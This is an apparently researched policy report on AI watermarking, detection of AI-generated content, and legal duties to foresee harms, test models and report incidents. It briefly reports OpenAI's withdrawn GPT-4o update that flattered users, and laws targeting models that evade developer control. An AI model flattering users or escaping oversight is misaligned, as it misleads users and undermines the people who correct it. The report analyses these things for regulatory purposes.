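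Many Claude users objected on other grounds. Some cancelled subscriptions because they thought the watermark would make the writing or code worse, and others feared it would identify them. The first worry has little support. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the watermark changed prose no more than a new random seed did. Code got slightly worse on one model, where the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent. It did not get worse on the other model.

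The privacy worry is harder to settle. Anthropic says that the watermark carries no information about the user, and the published method doesn't include any. But a provider could secretly give each customer a different key and identify a text's source by finding which key fits, and nobody outside the company could tell. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the lack of outside checks is the real failure of governance and call for independent audits of how providers manage their keys. Such an audit would answer the objection better than any assurance from the provider, but no body yet exists to accredit the auditors.

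### The case for marking

The best argument for a legal duty to mark AI-generated text is that it removes the competitive disadvantage of being the only company to do so. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that in an OpenAI survey, almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. A company that marks its text alone may lose customers to those that don't. The law has worked in the sense that it led Anthropic to adopt a watermark, which it did not use before. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region.

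Common rules also save work, because a provider can build one system of hidden marks and signed metadata and use most of it in both the EU and California. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules say these are aligned with California's, in a statement published in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. That is true of the broad approach to pictures but not of text, which California left out.

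Compliance is also cheap. Claude's text watermark uses no extra tokens, and SynthID-Text is free and open source. Platforms gain a quick way to label a large share of AI-made pictures without judging their content. They still need other tools for the rest, but those tools have fewer pictures to handle if marks catch the easy cases.

For pictures, these arguments outweigh the objections. A false accusation is much less likely than with text because the evidence in a picture is much stronger, and a credential also helps an honest photographer or designer show how a file was made. The defenders' case is weaker for text. The duty costs little, but few people can use the results, and those who can will often get no clear answer. The duty is still worth keeping to build up evidence on long documents, if schools and employers do not treat a positive result as proof.

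### Since 2 December

The duty began to apply to older systems when the transition ended. Anthropic has extended its text watermark to models released before August, including Fable 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, but warns that Sonnet 4.6 may not carry the mark reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how the model selects words. Providers that break the rule face the same maximum fines as makers of general-purpose models, according to figures in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

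No regulator appears to have announced a case in the first three days, and few are ready to bring one. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Poland's AI office began work on 28 October and describes it as the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies, order them to fix their systems or stop using them, and impose fines. The EU's technical standards for marking are still in preparation, so a regulator that found a weak watermark would have to use the Code and its own tests to argue what was feasible. If the Code proves inadequate, Article 50(7) lets the Commission impose common rules.

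## Recognising AI-generated content that carries no mark

Much AI-made content carries no mark because a user switched off an open-weight model's watermark or someone removed the mark later. Anyone trying to identify such content has to rely on traces the generator left by accident. The EU's Code of Practice calls this *forensic detection*.

A forensic detector compares an item with earlier examples of human and AI work and estimates which it resembles more. Engineers can only measure its error rate on samples, and the result may not hold for next year's models or for writers unlike those in the sample. With a watermark, they can calculate how often chance alone would produce the pattern.

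### How the detectors work

The oldest text detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model computes how likely each word is, given the words before it, and the detector averages the results. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so very predictable text looks machine-made.

Newer detectors are classifiers trained on examples. The best-known commercial one, Pangram, is trained on human texts paired with closely matched AI texts, so it picks up differences in style and not just in subject. In 2026, the much simpler method of showing a text to a frontier model and asking who wrote it caught up with Pangram.

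Image detectors look for physical and statistical oddities, such as the absence of the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves, or the regular traces that many generators leave when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. Audio detectors look for similar traces in the sound's frequencies, or for speech with no audible breaths. These signals are easily lost when a messaging app compresses a picture, discarding much of the fine detail a detector needs, or when a phone line cuts off the higher frequencies of a voice.

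### Who has to detect

The EU has the least demanding rules on detecting unmarked content. Under the European Commission's Code, a provider may, but need not, offer forensic detection for its own system's content after someone has stripped the marks. In June 2026 the drafters judged the methods too immature to meet the AI Act's standards. A provider that does offer forensic detection may limit the results to the same verified experts who can use its text watermark detector. California's free tool only has to read hidden records.

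India and China make platforms responsible for recognising unmarked AI-generated content. India's amended IT Rules have applied since 20 February 2026, and their detection duty covers social networks with more than five million registered users. According to *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a guide on the Indian government portal Vikaspedia, the platform must ask the user whether an upload is synthetic before publishing it, check the answer by "reasonable and appropriate" technical means, and label the upload if either the user or the check confirms that it is synthetic. The duty covers pictures, sound and video that people could mistake for real persons or events, but not text.

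The current rule requires a label with "prominent visibility". In April the ministry proposed a label that stays on screen throughout a video, according to the news site ThePrint, but it does not appear to have adopted that change. In late August it was still considering whether to bring another proposed amendment into force separately, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports.

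China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and include text. Article 6 of the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) makes platforms use three levels of label:

- *AI-generated*, if the file's metadata contains a hidden label.
- *Possibly AI-generated*, if the metadata has no label but the user declares the content to be AI-made.
- *Suspected AI-generated*, if there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI.

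Only the "suspected" label depends on forensic detection. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, checks for AI material that users have not declared and adds a cautionary tag, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

### A limit on text detectors, and the reply

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every text detector and relates two quantities.

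*Total variation* (TV) measures how much machine text differs from human text. For any set of texts, such as all those containing the word "delve", a machine and a person each have some probability of writing a text in the set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all possible sets. It is 0 if machines write exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

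*AUROC* measures how well a detector ranks texts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is not much better than guessing. If TV is 0.9, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995.

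The formula follows from the definition of TV. The texts a detector flags form a set, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. At a TV of 0.2, for example, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts can catch at most 21 percent of machine texts. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second, and the formula gives the largest area possible within this limit.

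Chakraborty and colleagues replied within weeks, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that this limit can rise when the detector examines more text. Suppose 60 percent of a chatbot's sentences have some feature that 40 percent of human sentences have. For one sentence, TV is 0.2. In 100 independent sentences, we would expect about 60 with the feature from the chatbot and 40 from a person, and the two counts rarely overlap by chance. TV for all 100 sentences is about 0.96, which raises the limit on AUROC to 0.999. Their example is a Twitter account, where a detector can read many posts before deciding whether a bot runs it.

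Sentences in a real text depend on one another, so detection improves more slowly as the text gets longer. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that a version of the result covers that case too. The result doesn't help with short texts or with documents in which a chatbot wrote only a few sentences.

Both results still hold, but Sadasivan and colleagues were wrong to expect in 2023 that detection would get harder, which they inferred from their estimate that TV shrank as models advanced. In 2026 a good detector catches 97 percent of fully AI-written texts while wrongly flagging about one human text in 10,000. By the same inequality, TV for those texts must be at least 0.97. Chatbots write fluently but still not as people do, probably because their developers train them towards a particular polished style. The limit matters more when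 someone deliberately makes AI text resemble human text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that companies sell "humanizers" for this purpose and guarantee that the results will evade detection.

### What the tests found

The same paper lists the detector companies' own claims, such as Pangram's 99.98 percent accuracy on AI-generated text. Outside tests support much of this for unedited text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and its rival GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither detector made a mistake. With only 200 human texts, though, the test could have missed a false positive rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

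The largest test, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction and other writing. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none as AI-written and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. The study also tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents. The table shows how often four of the detectors correctly judged whether a person or an AI wrote the words. ProseLens is a specialised research detector and Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model.

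| Origin of the text | Claude Fable 5.2 | Pangram 4.1 | ProseLens | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's ideas and words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| An AI's ideas in a person's words | 100% | 96.0% | 100% | 76.0% |
| An AI's ideas and words | 96.5% | 96.5% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| A person's ideas that an AI wrote up, rewrote or polished | 81.2% | not scored | 48.2% | 61.9% |

One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, though the finding that general-purpose models match its product does little to help the company. Accuracy has risen quickly since 2024, when GPT-4o judged the wording correctly only 55 percent of the time on the same sample. The collections are public, so the models may have seen them in training, but accuracy stayed high on stories published after the models were trained.

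The weak results in the last row partly reflect a problem of definition. Desai and colleagues count a text as AI prose however lightly a model edited it, and in one collection the lightest edits changed about 2 percent of the words. Pangram counts a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it. A law would face the same problem of definition. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that journals and conferences cannot currently enforce rules that let reviewers polish their reports with AI but not generate them.

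#### New models and other products

Detectors can also miss text from models newer than those they were trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on older versions and tested them on newer ones, with thresholds set to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. The detectors still caught more than 85 percent of rewrites from most new versions, but only 26.6 percent from GPT-5 and 3.8 percent from Muse-Glimmer, a model by Meta. Those two models' vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'.

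Keeping a separate detector for each version doesn't solve this. When Nakajima and Mizuno flagged any abstract that at least one of 23 detectors picked out, they wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions wrongly flagged 0.8 percent but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram likewise flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

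The choice of detector also matters, and a journalist's reputation could depend on it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) scored seven detectors, and Pangram came first with 0.982 out of 1, ahead of GPTZero with 0.909. Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human.

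#### Pictures and sound

Results for images, audio and video are much worse. In 2025 Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online the year before. Compared with older academic tests, the detectors' AUROC fell by about half for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Commercial products did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. In *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*, WITNESS, a human-rights group with a team that checks suspected deepfakes, similarly reports significant errors of both kinds, which vary with file type and context.

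India's detection requirement therefore leaves out text, even though the tools work best on it, and covers the content they are worst at detecting. The government seems aware that the tools need work. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that it has approved 13 projects to develop deepfake detection, including one to detect deepfake voices in real time.

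### People writing in a second language

In the best-known study of unfair errors, from 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford gave seven detectors 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but almost none of a set by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged predictable text, and people with smaller vocabularies use more common words, which are easier to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate dropped to about 12 percent, so using AI would have made the students less likely to be flagged.

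Today's best detectors can't be biased to that degree. Pangram flagged none of Desai and colleagues' 9,687 human texts. If it wrongly flagged 61 percent of second-language writers, that result would be possible only if practically none of the texts were by such writers. There could still be a smaller bias, since the researchers pooled all English texts. They left out texts in other languages because they suspected that some were machine translations. Nakajima and Mizuno cite other research finding that the remaining false flags fall unevenly. Schools also use older and cheaper detectors, and a law's "automated tool" could be one of those.

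### What a flag is worth

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays. Students wrote 700 without help and wrote another 200 themselves but had a chatbot polish them, which the school allows. A chatbot wrote the other 100. At the rates in the table, Claude Fable 5.2 would flag about 97 of the 100 chatbot-written essays, about 162 of the polished ones, and probably none of the 700. Nearly all 259 flags would be correct that a chatbot produced the wording, but 162 would be on essays by students who had followed the rules.

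A school could use a detector with a middle category such as "mixed", but errors are more common in that category. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence results were also counted as AI use.

Flags are more useful if the rule bans all AI writing. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4 percent of the track's submissions. If the false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured on abstracts holds for full papers, we would expect fewer than one of the roughly 970 submissions to be wrongly flagged. Anyone who was wrongly rejected would still need a way to contest the decision.

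A platform checking pictures is in a worse position. If 1 percent of its 10 million daily uploads are AI-made and undeclared, and its detector catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine pictures, it would flag 80,000 pictures correctly and 495,000 wrongly each day. About one label in seven would be right. These rates are invented, but they are not pessimistic given the evidence on images. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent before half the labels were correct.

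### A duty to offer a detector

As of December 2026, a duty to give the public a forensic detector is workable for long English text. Checking 1,000 documents costs about $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 with Pangram. The Code's judgement that the methods are immature is out of date for this kind of text. The benefit would be modest, because anyone can already ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-generated, and platforms have begun to buy detectors without being required to. The newsletter site Substack has built in Pangram's detector, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

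A detection mandate should cover whether *an AI* wrote the text. The Code's optional measure covers whether the provider's own system wrote it, which is much harder to establish. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98 percent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35 percent of texts from eight other developers. Providers should also have to publish error rates by text length, amount of editing and the writer's first language, and repeat the tests when important new models appear.

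There is also a privacy risk. Given a similar prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. An institution that sends every text to a frontier model to check whether AI wrote it could also find out who wrote the anonymous ones.

A duty to offer a public detector for pictures and sound is feasible but unlikely to help, because the detector would often be wrong about the content people were arguing over. Limiting access to experts, as the Code allows, is sensible for these formats.

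### A duty to label what the detector flags

Platforms can comply with the Indian rule, because it requires only reasonable measures, but its forensic requirement is unlikely to help. If the forensic tool alone confirms that a video is synthetic, the platform must label it as synthetic, with no room for doubt. WITNESS points out that users have no right to notice or appeal, and that a platform that fails to act on synthetic content risks losing its legal protection for what users post. Platforms will therefore prefer to label too much rather than too little, and could label a genuine video of police violence as synthetic.

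China's "suspected" label better reflects the uncertainty of the evidence, and the platform uses it only after checking metadata and asking the user. But the platform must also write information about the content into the file, so a genuine photograph labelled by mistake may still be treated as suspect on other sites. Platforms can carry out the forensic step, but it is unlikely to help with pictures and sound until the tools improve.

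India could have the label say "suspected" when a detection tool is the only evidence, and let users contest it. WITNESS also wants developers to embed provenance information when content is created, so that platforms would have something more reliable to check than how a picture looks.

### A duty to catch everything

A law requiring platforms to find all AI-generated content without flagging any human work would be impossible to comply with when some AI output is identical to human work. More generally, whenever the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human content is below 1, any detector will miss some AI content or flag some human work. TV is closer to 1 for longer texts, but platforms can't make their users write more.

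Another clause in India's rules comes close to such a demand. WITNESS notes that services which enable synthetic content must use automated measures to prevent any of it that violates "any law for the time being in force". Even software that recognised every fake could not always determine whether one was defamatory, because that can depend on facts outside the video. Services therefore lack the information to comply if the clause requires them to prevent every violation. They could easily comply if it only requires some filter, but the simplest filter would block a lot of lawful satire.

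## Duties to identify harms in advance

Some laws require developers to identify the harms a model might cause before anyone suffers them. Such a duty demands more when it covers more harms or requires the developer to be more certain. Four texts take different approaches: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53, California's vetoed SB 1047 and Colorado's 2024 AI law.

### Four wordings

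The EU Code sets out a procedure. Its text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who drafted it assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Each signatory has to:

1. compile a list of possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, drawing on research, past incidents and experience with similar models
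2. pick out the systemic ones, which arise from the abilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale
3. add four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation
4. write scenarios for each risk, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with limits that the company has set and justified.

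If a risk is above the limit, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced it.

California's SB 53 specifies the harms that large developers must assess. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce these risks, and must follow it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, this applies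 to about five to eight companies.

The standard in SB 1047 changed while the bill was before the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June version, which required developers to adopt a protocol before training a model. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor altered copies of it would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had to identify tests sufficient to give that assurance. Critical harms included mass casualties from CBRN weapons, very destructive cyberattacks, serious crimes by a model acting on its own, and "other grave harms" of similar severity.

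In August 2024, SB 1047's author replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in the bill. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers could not foresee every potential harm. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the open-ended category of grave harms.

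Colorado's 2024 law covered one harm, algorithmic discrimination. It required companies that made or used "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

The Colorado law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the legal news site LawFuel reports that the US Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April 2026, arguing that the law's provisions on diversity classified people unconstitutionally. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It drops the duty of care, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)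 reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it.

### Why nobody can list every harm

Suppose a law went further than these four and required a developer to identify every harm its model could cause. The maker of a hospital's sepsis alarm could make a fair attempt, because it knows who will use the alarm and for what. The maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know either of these things. People use the same model to plan weddings, write software and practise difficult conversations, and next year they will use it in ways nobody has thought of yet.

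The harm also depends on who deploys the model and how. If a model leaves one line out of a summary, a book club may never notice, but in a hospital discharge note the missing line could be the patient's allergy. The developer sees neither document when it lists possible harms.

Users can also discover abilities after release. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to their questions raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent, when the model was already on the market. People can also connect a released model to new tools or train it further, and a developer that has published the weights may never learn of these changes.

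A developer could comply on paper with a duty to list every harm in advance by writing that its model "may contribute to any harm people can do with words or code". That statement is complete, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to test or fix. Any list specific enough to help with those decisions will omit some harms.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note on SB 1047, gives a more theoretical reason for doubt. It compares AI models to Rule 30, a one-line program whose behaviour nobody knows how to predict without running it. It also cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a neural network can be NP-complete, meaning no one knows an efficient method that works in every case. But that proof is about checking for a problem someone has already named. A complete list of harms is hard to make mainly because it requires information about uses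 that don't exist yet, which more computing power would not supply.

### Working backwards from a short list

A developer can keep the list short by starting from the harm instead of the uses. *Threat modelling* means writing out the steps someone could take to cause a particular harm and asking how much the model would help with each.

Suppose a criminal wants to shut down a hospital's computers. He has to find a way in, write code that exploits it, and spread through the network unnoticed. If his chances at the three steps are 50, 10 and 40 percent, he succeeds 2 percent of the time. If a model raises his chance of writing the code from 10 to 60 percent and doesn't help with the other steps, he succeeds 12 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but a developer can use this exercise to identify which ability it should measure and restrict, even if the model has many other uses.

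Developers have few past cases from which to estimate the risk of rare disasters. The EU Code therefore suggests expert panels, along with incident databases, forecasts and interviews with the people a model might affect. In one common method, each expert makes an estimate alone, reads the others' anonymous reasons and then revises. If ten biologists still give estimates ranging from 1 to 40 percent, the developer has learned that the risk is highly uncertain, which is a reason to leave a wide safety margin.

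Developers can also estimate how many risks are missing from a list, using a method that biologists use to count fish and software engineers have used to count bugs. Two teams draw up lists separately. If one names 40 risks, the other names 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so they have probably missed about four. If only 10 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 120, and the teams would have missed half. The estimate is too low if both teams relied on the same sources, and it doesn't include risks that neither team could have imagined.

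Monitoring after release can catch some harms that were missed beforehand. The Code's examples include user feedback, channels for anonymous reports, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office told signatories that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Such analysis works for hosted models, but a company that has published the weights has to rely mostly on public signs of misuse.

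### Whose job it is to foresee

Some critics think these duties fall on the wrong party. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to a harmful website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious content on the linked page, which the model never sees. To be sure of refusing to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

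Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, objects that the RAISE Act tries to ensure safety through the model, when the real risk of AI-assisted weapons comes from access to dangerous materials. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers regulating how people use AI feasible, but regulating the development of new models much less so, because the knowledge is public and regulators in one country can't control developers in another. He also doubts that safety tests before release would be effective, because there are so many risks and people use models in so many ways.

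The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He accepts many of their points but argues that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful, because some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the product or its setting.

O'Keefe's answer fits the evidence better, because harms differ in how much the model contributes. Criminals wrote persuasive emails long before chatbots, so a developer's foresight adds little protection beyond a good spam filter. But finding unknown flaws in software takes rare skill, and a model that provides it creates most of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding. Models have since become much more capable, as shown by Mythos, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026. The EU Code accounts for differences in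 how much models contribute by counting a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced abilities. For hiring software, the employer's choices matter as much as the model, and Colorado's 2024 law put duties on both the developer and the employer.

The essay also argues mainly against relying on developers to *prevent* misuse. A developer can foresee phishing without being able to stop it, and a warning would still help the people who run email systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They argue that outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that finds a danger it can't fix must then admit to releasing a dangerous product, and may prefer not to look. That is a good reason to involve outsiders, but they depend on the developer for access. Before release, only the developer has the model,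 including the version without safeguards, and afterwards it may have the usage records as well.

Negligence law has long dealt with developers' objection that they can't predict the future. Courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred and taken precautions. The defendant need not have foreseen every detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords held the Post Office liable.

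Calvin calls reasonable care the most common standard in existing liability law, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stresses that the standard doesn't require developers to prevent all harms. But courts apply it to an accident that has already happened, while developers have to apply it without knowing which of many possible accidents will occur. Judges and juries also tend to find an event more foreseeable once it has occurred. A developer that wrote down its reasoning before release, for example in a published framework, is therefore in a better position in court.

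### What the frameworks contain

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means much of the shortfall is not due to technical limits.

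Most companies scored near zero on finding risks that nobody had identified before. The frameworks concentrate on a few familiar dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most cover CBRN weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour, and that a minority add risks such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many frameworks don't explicitly connect a model's abilities to the real-world harm those abilities could cause, which is the purpose of threat modelling.

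Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies made vague promises, writing that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it promises. SB 53 could make the promises vaguer, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and precise promises create a legal risk that vague ones mostly avoid. The scores date from before the law took effect, so they can't show whether this has happened.

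#### Release decisions

Frameworks have changed how companies release some models. Anthropic's framework required stricter safeguards for models that reached a certain level of weapons-related ability. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online.

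It is harder to show that a framework has kept a model off the market. The withheld Mythos model is the obvious candidate, but a company can withhold a model without a framework. The laws don't help much. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, so there may be no public record of a model that a framework stopped. The EU Code requires a detailed justification for going ahead, but only the AI Office receives the full version.

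Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an unsafe model first. The AI Office told signatories in July that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence, Uuk reports.

#### Harms outside the frameworks

The companies' frameworks did not cover several of the most public failures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. The company later wrote that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had no specific test for flattery and its other results looked good. Monitoring after release worked better than foresight in this case, since users noticed the problem almost at once.

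Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. xAI's framework focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although this harm was easy to foresee. The EU Code names non-consensual intimate images among the examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible harms, and xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter. A longer list would have solved the problem only if someone at the company had acted on it.

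### Which wordings work

As of December 2026, no developer could meet a duty to identify every harm of a general-purpose model, because the necessary information doesn't exist. One clause of SB 1047's June wording came close to imposing such a duty. Developers had no known method, and still have none, for determining before training which tests would be sufficient for a model, let alone for copies that strangers would later alter. They could have complied with the reasonable-care version, despite its open-ended list of harms, because it required only sensible precautions. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody knows how well that version would have worked.

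The EU wording is workable and the best of the four. It sets a minimum list of harms, requires companies to look for others, and ties the release decision to what they find. Its main weakness is that each company sets its own limits, so the AI Office needs people who can challenge those limits. The Code's drafters recommended 100 staff for the Office's safety unit, and a separate team to follow frontier developments because nobody had that job. A small but useful change to the Code would require companies to publish each case in which their framework delayed, restricted or stopped a release.

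SB 53 is easy to comply with but unlikely to help find harms that aren't already on its list. It also leaves out harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand separate suicides, no single incident would reach the law's threshold of 50 deaths. California could fix this by also adding up similar incidents over a year. The law is more useful for the disasters on its list, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did.

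Colorado's original duty was probably workable, because it covered one harm in a limited set of decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) now requires developers to tell the companies that use their software about "known" risks and limitations. In discrimination cases, developers are liable only for uses they intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. This is easy to comply with, but a developer that never looks for bias has no known bias to disclose. The act's definition of a material update has better wording, covering changes that a developer "knows or reasonably should know" will matter. Using the same words for risks would restore much of the original duty.

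The new law does more for people after a decision has gone against them. They can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and the legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

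## Duties to test models, undergo audits and report incidents

A developer that has listed the harms its model might cause still has to find out whether the model can cause them. Frontier-model laws therefore also cover testing, outside checks and incident reporting. Debates about these laws tend to treat four separate demands as one: that a developer test its model and publish the results, prove the model safe, have an auditor check whether it followed its own framework, and report incidents.

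### What the rules require, and when

| Rules | Testing | Outside check | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluate the most capable models for systemic risks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release | No duty | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
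| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | No duty | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a framework, from 2028 | Annual independent audit, from 2028 | Yes |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Show new models to the government 30 days before release (voluntary) | Government testers | No |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

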